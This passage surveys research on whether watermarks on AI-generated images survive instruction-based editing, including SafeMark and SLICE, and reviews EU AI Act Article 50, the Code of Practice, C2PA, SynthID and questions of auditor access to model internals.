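*Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) measured the loss. Wu, Li and colleagues edited watermarked images with FLUX.1 Kontext, a transformer that follows written instructions, and set the detection threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. VINE and TrustMark add watermarks to existing images, while SleeperMark adds its watermark during generation. The table also shows the results for SafeMark, their modified version of the editor.

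| Mark | Pictures | Detected after ordinary editing | Detected after editing with SafeMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | Bedrooms | 23.9% | 100% |
| VINE | Churches | 42.2% | 100% |
| VINE | General scenes | 65.0% | 100% |
| TrustMark | Bedrooms | 16.1% | 100% |
| TrustMark | Churches | 41.7% | 99.4% |
| TrustMark | General scenes | 60.6% | 98.9% |
| SleeperMark | Bedrooms | 17.8% | 99.4% |
| SleeperMark | Churches | 33.9% | 100% |
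| SleeperMark | General scenes | 75.0% | 97.8% |

The instructions for bedrooms and churches changed the whole scene, such as turning a church into a gothic cathedral. The instructions for general scenes included small additions, such as a butterfly, which may explain why more marks survived. The editing method also matters. After edits with DiffusionCLIP, an older method, the same three marks remained detectable in 95% to 100% of bedroom and church pictures.

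Added noise does not fully explain the watermark losses with FLUX.1 Kontext. This editor starts from fresh noise and uses the marked picture as a reference at every step, so it never adds noise to that picture. More likely, it redraws the scene without copying the mark.

Wu and colleagues also tried retraining the VINE and TrustMark detectors on edited pictures. With up to 3,200 training edits, detection on new bedroom pictures stayed between 15% and 23%. They conclude that editing had destroyed the information. If $I$ bits of information about a random $B$-bit message survive, the chance that a decoder gets at least one bit wrong satisfies

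$$P_{\text{error}} \ge 1-\frac{I+1}{B}.$$

If 49 bits of information about a 100-bit message survived, every decoder would make at least one error in at least half of the messages. But we can't use this bound to work out how much information survived. The 3,200 edits came from only 50 original pictures, which the detectors memorised, so a larger and more varied set might give better results.

### Training the editor to keep the mark

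SafeMark changes the editor instead of the detector. During training, the original editor produces a reference edit $x_{\text{ref}}$, and the modified editor produces $x_{\text{edit}}$ from the same picture, instruction and noise. Training minimises

$$L = \lambda_{\text{sem}}\lVert x_{\text{edit}}-x_{\text{ref}}\rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{wm}}\max(0,\tau-A),$$

where $A$ is a smooth measure of how accurately the detector reads the message and $\tau$ is its target. The first term keeps the edit close to the original editor's result, and the second penalises losing the mark.

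For FLUX.1 Kontext, Wu and colleagues trained a small LoRA add-on that acts only in the last 6 of 28 steps, when the layout is settled but fine detail can still be adjusted. When the add-on ran at all 28 steps in a preliminary test, the watermark survived, but the editor no longer carried out some instructions, such as turning a room into a bamboo one. Restricting the add-on to the late steps avoided this problem, although it still softened some brush strokes and rain streaks.

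A high detection rate could also mean that the editor was stamping the training message onto every picture. Two controls provide evidence against this. The detector found the mark in at most 1.1% of pictures that had no mark before they were edited with SafeMark. When pictures watermarked with VINE and TrustMark contained new random messages, the detector recovered 92% to 99% of the bits in those messages, while agreement with the training message stayed at chance.

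These results show that an editing service can train its editor to preserve a mark. Wu and colleagues trained a separate version for each combination of mark and picture type, so they did not show that one editor can preserve every mark. They also did not test Tree-Ring or edits to activations.

### Making a change of content show up

SafeMark can preserve a watermark while an edit turns a church into a gothic cathedral. The detector would correctly find the original mark, but someone might then assume that the original picture showed a cathedral. *SLICE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to make such a change detectable.

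SLICE first generates an unmarked reference picture. A vision-language model writes separate descriptions of its subject, environment, action and detail. Each description then determines the starting noise in its own region of the latent grid:

$$z_T(p) = H\bigl(E(s_k),\,p,\,\text{key}\bigr).$$

Here $s_k$ is the description for that region, $E$ a text encoder, $p$ a grid position, and $H$ a function that uses the secret key to turn these inputs into noise. The model generates the marked picture from this noise and the original prompt.

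The detector checks a picture by describing it again, rebuilding the expected noise and comparing that with the noise recovered by inversion. If the whole grid and all four regions match well enough, it reports the picture as intact. If the grid matches overall but a region fails, it reports local tampering. If the overall match fails, it reports either severe damage or no mark.

In a case study, Gao and colleagues changed a picture of a girl in a yellow hat into one of a boy staring forward. The detector required more than 35 matching positions in each region.

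| Region | Matches in the original | Matches after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 133 | 55 |
| Environment | 152 | 75 |
| Action | 90 | 26 |
| Detail | 111 | 33 |

The detector correctly reported tampering because the action and detail regions failed, but the subject region passed even though the girl had become a boy. In this example, SLICE was better at detecting an edit than at identifying what had changed. An edit that altered only perceived gender might have gone undetected.

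A larger test used pictures with plausible local changes. SLICE's detector accepted the mark in 19% of cases, a large improvement on the 81% for SEAL, an earlier scheme that ties the mark to the picture's overall meaning. The test does not measure whether SLICE identifies the right region. In the paper's theory, a report of local tampering counts as finding the mark. If the experiment used the same rule, SLICE mostly reported that these pictures had no valid mark.

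The method also assumes that the reference picture and the marked one fit the same descriptions. They share a prompt but start from different noise, so an attribute the prompt doesn't specify, such as a lawyer's perceived gender, could differ without any tampering. Gao and colleagues found that the vision-language model described the two pictures most similarly when instructed in Chinese. With instructions in other languages, its descriptions of action and detail differed noticeably between the pictures.

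An auditor's intervention could trigger the tampering report if it changed the marked picture enough to alter a description. But if the provider adds glasses in both the reference run and the marked run, the description already includes them and the regions should match. SLICE would then classify the picture as intact, even though an intervention added the glasses.

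## What do marking standards ask for, and can internal evidence meet them?

SLICE is meant to show whether someone has changed what a marked picture depicts. Marking laws are meant only to let people find out that AI made or altered a picture. In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the provider of an image generator, usually the company that puts it on the market, to ensure that the generator's pictures are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated".

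The duty began on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. That deadline has passed, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

### What Article 50 covers

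In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) treats marking and detection as two separate duties. A provider that marks its pictures but offers no way to detect the marks does not comply. Together, the marks and detectors have to meet four requirements as far as is technically feasible:

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Effective | People can use the detector to tell the provider's AI pictures from other pictures |
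| Reliable | The detector is accurate on unaltered files of every kind the system makes |
| Robust | The detector stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks |
| Interoperable | Detection works across companies, whichever marks they use |

Providers have to keep up with the state of the art, which need not include experimental research methods. Most interventions on activations are still experimental.

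The article exempts standard editing, such as removing red-eye or reducing noise, but altering a person's skin colour or body shape requires a mark. An editing service that used a concept direction to change the skin colour of someone in a photograph would therefore have to mark the result. A picture generated from noise needs a mark whether or not the same direction was added during generation.

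Open-source systems must also comply, but open-source components are exempt. A company that builds a picture website on a model's published weights therefore has a marking duty, while someone who publishes only the weights may not. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, along with their outputs. A researcher could probably use an edited copy of a model to make unmarked test pictures for a study, but not unmarked illustrations for a magazine.

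The required mark only has to show that a picture is of artificial origin. It need not identify who created the picture, and providers need not keep a full history of the file.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns these general requirements into specific measures. The Code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, though signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Providers that choose another way have to show that their own measures are adequate.

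For pictures, the Code requires at least two layers of marking, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements. One layer is digitally signed metadata, a record attached to the file that states whether AI generated or altered the content. The other is an invisible watermark in the picture. A single layer is enough for a generator built into a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, if pictures cannot leave the device. Providers may also keep logs or fingerprints of their outputs, but these are not enough on their own.

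Signatories must provide a free detector for each kind of mark, and must open it to the general public if the public may see the pictures. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests, but not journalists, researchers or authorities. Users can download a signed copy of the result, which includes a fingerprint of the file and the time of the check. A signatory may replace a detector only with one that works at least as well and still recognises the older marks.

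The Code calls for low error rates but gives no maximum. Signatories have to test their detectors on their own marked pictures and on other content, preferably with files not used to develop the system. They also have to report how accuracy varies with the size, variety and subject matter of the content. Further tests cover compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as well as attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto another picture.

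Error rates matter more when there are many detectors. Suppose 50 companies each offer a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked pictures. If the errors are independent, checking an unmarked photograph with all 50 gives at least one false alarm about 40% of the time ($1-0.99^{50}\approx0.395$). The Code requires signatories to provide interoperability by 2 February 2027. One option is a public "signpost" in the picture that shows which detector to use. An ordinary photograph has no signpost, so software that relied on signposts would run none of the 50 detectors on it and would avoid these false alarms.

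The Code is more lenient about models whose weights anyone can download. According to *EU AI Act*, a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the first draft suggested encoding marks in these models' weights during training. The final version only encourages model providers to build in watermarking. For open-source releases, the documentation only has to advise users not to remove metadata marks.

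A user who controls the sampling loop can avoid a Tree-Ring watermark by starting from ordinary noise. A mark in the decoder's weights may not last either, because related models often share an autoencoder, so the user can swap in an unmarked one. Signed metadata is also weaker evidence when the generator runs on the user's own computer. The Code acknowledges that a provider may be unable to keep the signing key secret there, and anyone who extracts the key could use it to sign other files.

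Bontcheva and colleagues also consider forensic detection, which looks for traces that a generator leaves even when nobody has added a mark. They judge it too immature to meet the requirements, so it is optional. Providers may restrict its results to verified experts. Forensic detection would include methods such as DNA, which tries to identify the model that made a picture.

### Signed metadata and SynthID

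The Code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the Code's description. C2PA is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Under C2PA, the program that makes or edits a picture writes a record, called a manifest, of which tool it used and when, then signs it with a private key. Other software can check the signature and detect whether anyone has changed the manifest or the picture since.

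OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to its pictures since 2024. In May 2026, it partnered with Google to add SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to new pictures, and opened a website where anyone can check a file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that it uses both because metadata can hold detailed information but a screenshot or file conversion can remove it, while a watermark holds less information but is more likely to survive.

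Developers can run the same check through a service described in OpenAI's *Content provenance*. The service reports on the two layers separately, so a file can have a trusted manifest but no detectable watermark. It counts a manifest as a detection only if the manifest is valid, names OpenAI as its issuer and records that AI generated the content. A valid manifest from a camera maker therefore gives a negative result, as does a picture from another company's generator or an OpenAI picture that has lost both marks.

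A positive result shows that an OpenAI tool probably processed the picture, but not whether the tool created the whole scene or retouched a photograph. OpenAI also warns that the result does not show whether the content is accurate. Its help page gives detection rates for its text watermark (between 42% and 69% across the EU's languages at standard strength, with a 1% false-alarm rate) but none for pictures. Without a rate for pictures, outsiders cannot tell how strongly a missing watermark suggests that a picture did not come from OpenAI.

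Rules elsewhere combine similar requirements. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a visible label on pictures that might mislead the public and a hidden label in the metadata. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and to embed a hidden disclosure that includes the provider, the system's version and the time. The legislature moved the Act's start date to 2 August 2026. The International Organization for Standardization has been turning C2PA's specification into an international standard, ISO 22144.

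### Comparing internal evidence with marks

All these rules need a check that works on a single file and that outsiders can run without the model's weights. Its error rates must be measurable, and it must keep working when the provider updates the model. The table compares four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Examines the file | Works without the weights | Error rate for a file | Works after a model update |
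|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Yes, if still attached | Yes | Depends mainly on how safe the signing key is | Yes |
| Watermark in the finished pixels | Yes | Yes, with the provider's detector | Measurable | Yes, if the provider keeps the mark |
| Comparison of candidate models (DNA) | Yes | No | Measured for 24 models | Needs every version |
| Concept injection | No | No | None | Needs a new experiment |

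Concept injection does not meet the requirement in the first column. The experiment does not use the file under investigation, so it cannot have a false-alarm rate for files.

DNA does examine the file, but it has to run every candidate's network. A company that wanted the public to use such a detector would have to release its weights or run the comparison itself, and it would still need its competitors' networks. That is much harder than providing a watermark detector, which can be a small separate program.

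A concept direction belongs to a particular layer of a particular model, so the auditor has to find it again after the model is retrained. A provider can, however, put the same pixel watermark on images from both the old model and the new one. To meet the Code's rule on older marks with an internal method, the provider would have to keep every past version of the model in working order.

An intervention designed to insert a watermark, as in ROBIN, can directly help a provider comply. The provider would still have to show that the mark is detectable in finished files, and evidence about which activations carry it would not replace that test.

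### How interventions could help a provider

Interventions could be more useful for testing marks than for replacing them. The Code requires signatories to test their marks before releasing a system and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use. If a provider steers activations to balance perceived gender, or has erased a concept from the weights, its test pictures should come from the steered or edited model, because a detection rate measured on the original model may not apply.

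The provider can run the same seeds with steering on and off and compare how often the detector finds the mark. It should repeat the comparison after compressing and cropping the pictures, because steering may leave a mark detectable but too weak to survive those edits. Suppose the detector's threshold is 5, and marked pictures score 9 without steering and 7 with it. The detector finds the mark in both, but if compression lowers each score by 3, it finds the mark only in the pictures made without steering.

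The provider needs about 760 independent pictures in each condition to have an 80% chance of noticing a small fall in detection, from 99% to 97%, at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same seeds in both conditions may reduce this number if the same seeds tend to fail in both. The provider should also report results separately for each kind of picture that the steering makes more common, because an average could hide frequent failures on, say, the darker pictures.

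Providers could also use interventions to document attributes that marks leave out. The Code encourages them to record the system's name, the company and the time in the metadata, and allows them to add the model's version. For altered pictures, it encourages them to record the operation, such as removing an object. None of this information shows that a model generates nearly all doctors as White, or that an erased concept returns after a small change to the activations.

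A provider could publish an audit report for each model version and use the version number in a picture's metadata to link the picture to its report. A newspaper that received a marked picture of a doctor could then look up how often that version draws doctors as women, at which guidance scales, and whether steering was on by default. The report would describe the model's general behaviour and could not explain why the doctor in this picture is a man. If steering chose a group at random for each batch, as it does in DiffLens, the provider could also record that choice in the metadata, which would give direct evidence about the individual run.

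A valid mark is not evidence that a picture is fair or true. The doctors in SDXL's images were almost all White, and every one of those images could have carried a perfect watermark. A mark is not evidence that a picture is false either, since a marked diagram can be accurate. People can also be misled by an unmarked photograph with a false caption. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the visible labels they specify for deepfakes are not meant to indicate trustworthiness. The European Commission notes that meeting the transparency rules does not make a system or its output lawful.

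### Should auditors have access to the internals?

Auditors already have the access they need to open-weight models. The dispute is over access to closed systems, where the provider decides who can examine the activations.

Current marking rules give outsiders little of this access. The Code lets authorities request a signatory's compliance documents and access to its marks and detectors, but it does not mention access to activations. The July amendment lets the Commission's AI Office demand information from the companies it supervises directly and carry out inspections. A company that refuses may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. However, these powers exist to enforce the Act, and Article 50 sets no limit on demographic skew, so an investigation into missing watermarks would rarely give the office a reason to look for a gender direction.

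The amendment describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest. It allows providers and deployers of any AI system to process sensitive personal data for this purpose, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. For example, a provider might test a face classifier on real people of known ethnicity before relying on it in an audit. The permission does not extend to an outside auditor who wants access to a company's model.

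The main argument for access is that tests of finished pictures can miss what matters. For example, SAE-Audit brought back most of the erased objects it tested, where ordinary prompts had not. An auditor with access could also check whether a balanced set of pictures depends on a steering step that the provider can switch off after the audit.

How much this matters depends on who can alter the model. If users can download the weights, they can look for the erased concept, and some will probably find it. If they can only send prompts to a website, a concept that no prompt can reach does much less harm. A regulator may then learn more from a large test with hostile prompts than from an injection. An auditor can establish that a skew exists without access to the model's internals, but that access still helps in finding the cause.

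Companies have good reasons to object to giving others access to their weights. Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, so each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. Audit results can also be dangerous, because a direction that reveals leftover nudity can be used to restore it. The amendment protects business secrets when the AI Office shares its case file with the companies involved, but it does not protect a company whose weights have been stolen.

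A more serious objection to making internal audits a pass-or-fail test is that the methods are weak. SAE-Audit's success with erased cats fell sharply in new scenes, and a fine based on such an unstable result would be hard to defend. Providers might also train their models to pass the prescribed audit.

Secrecy and security seem easier to handle. An auditor could work on the provider's own computers and take away only pictures and summary statistics. To prevent the provider from substituting a different model, the provider would first register a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. The auditor would then choose the prompts and seeds, and watch some of the runs in person. This is safer than handing over the weights and requires less trust than Rahman and colleagues' proposal, in which the provider carries out all the runs itself.

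The fingerprint shows that the model stayed the same during the audit, but not that the public uses that model. The auditor would also need to generate pictures through the public service and compare them with the registered model's output, using the same seeds if the service allows it. If the service doesn't, a signed manifest with the model's version would help, but only if the auditor trusts the provider to fill it in correctly.

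Until the methods improve, regulators could use such access to investigate specific claims and ask for further tests, without basing penalties on a single injection. They may do best to start with a provider that says it has removed a concept from a model and plans to release the weights. The auditor needs access before the release because the provider can't withdraw every copy afterward.
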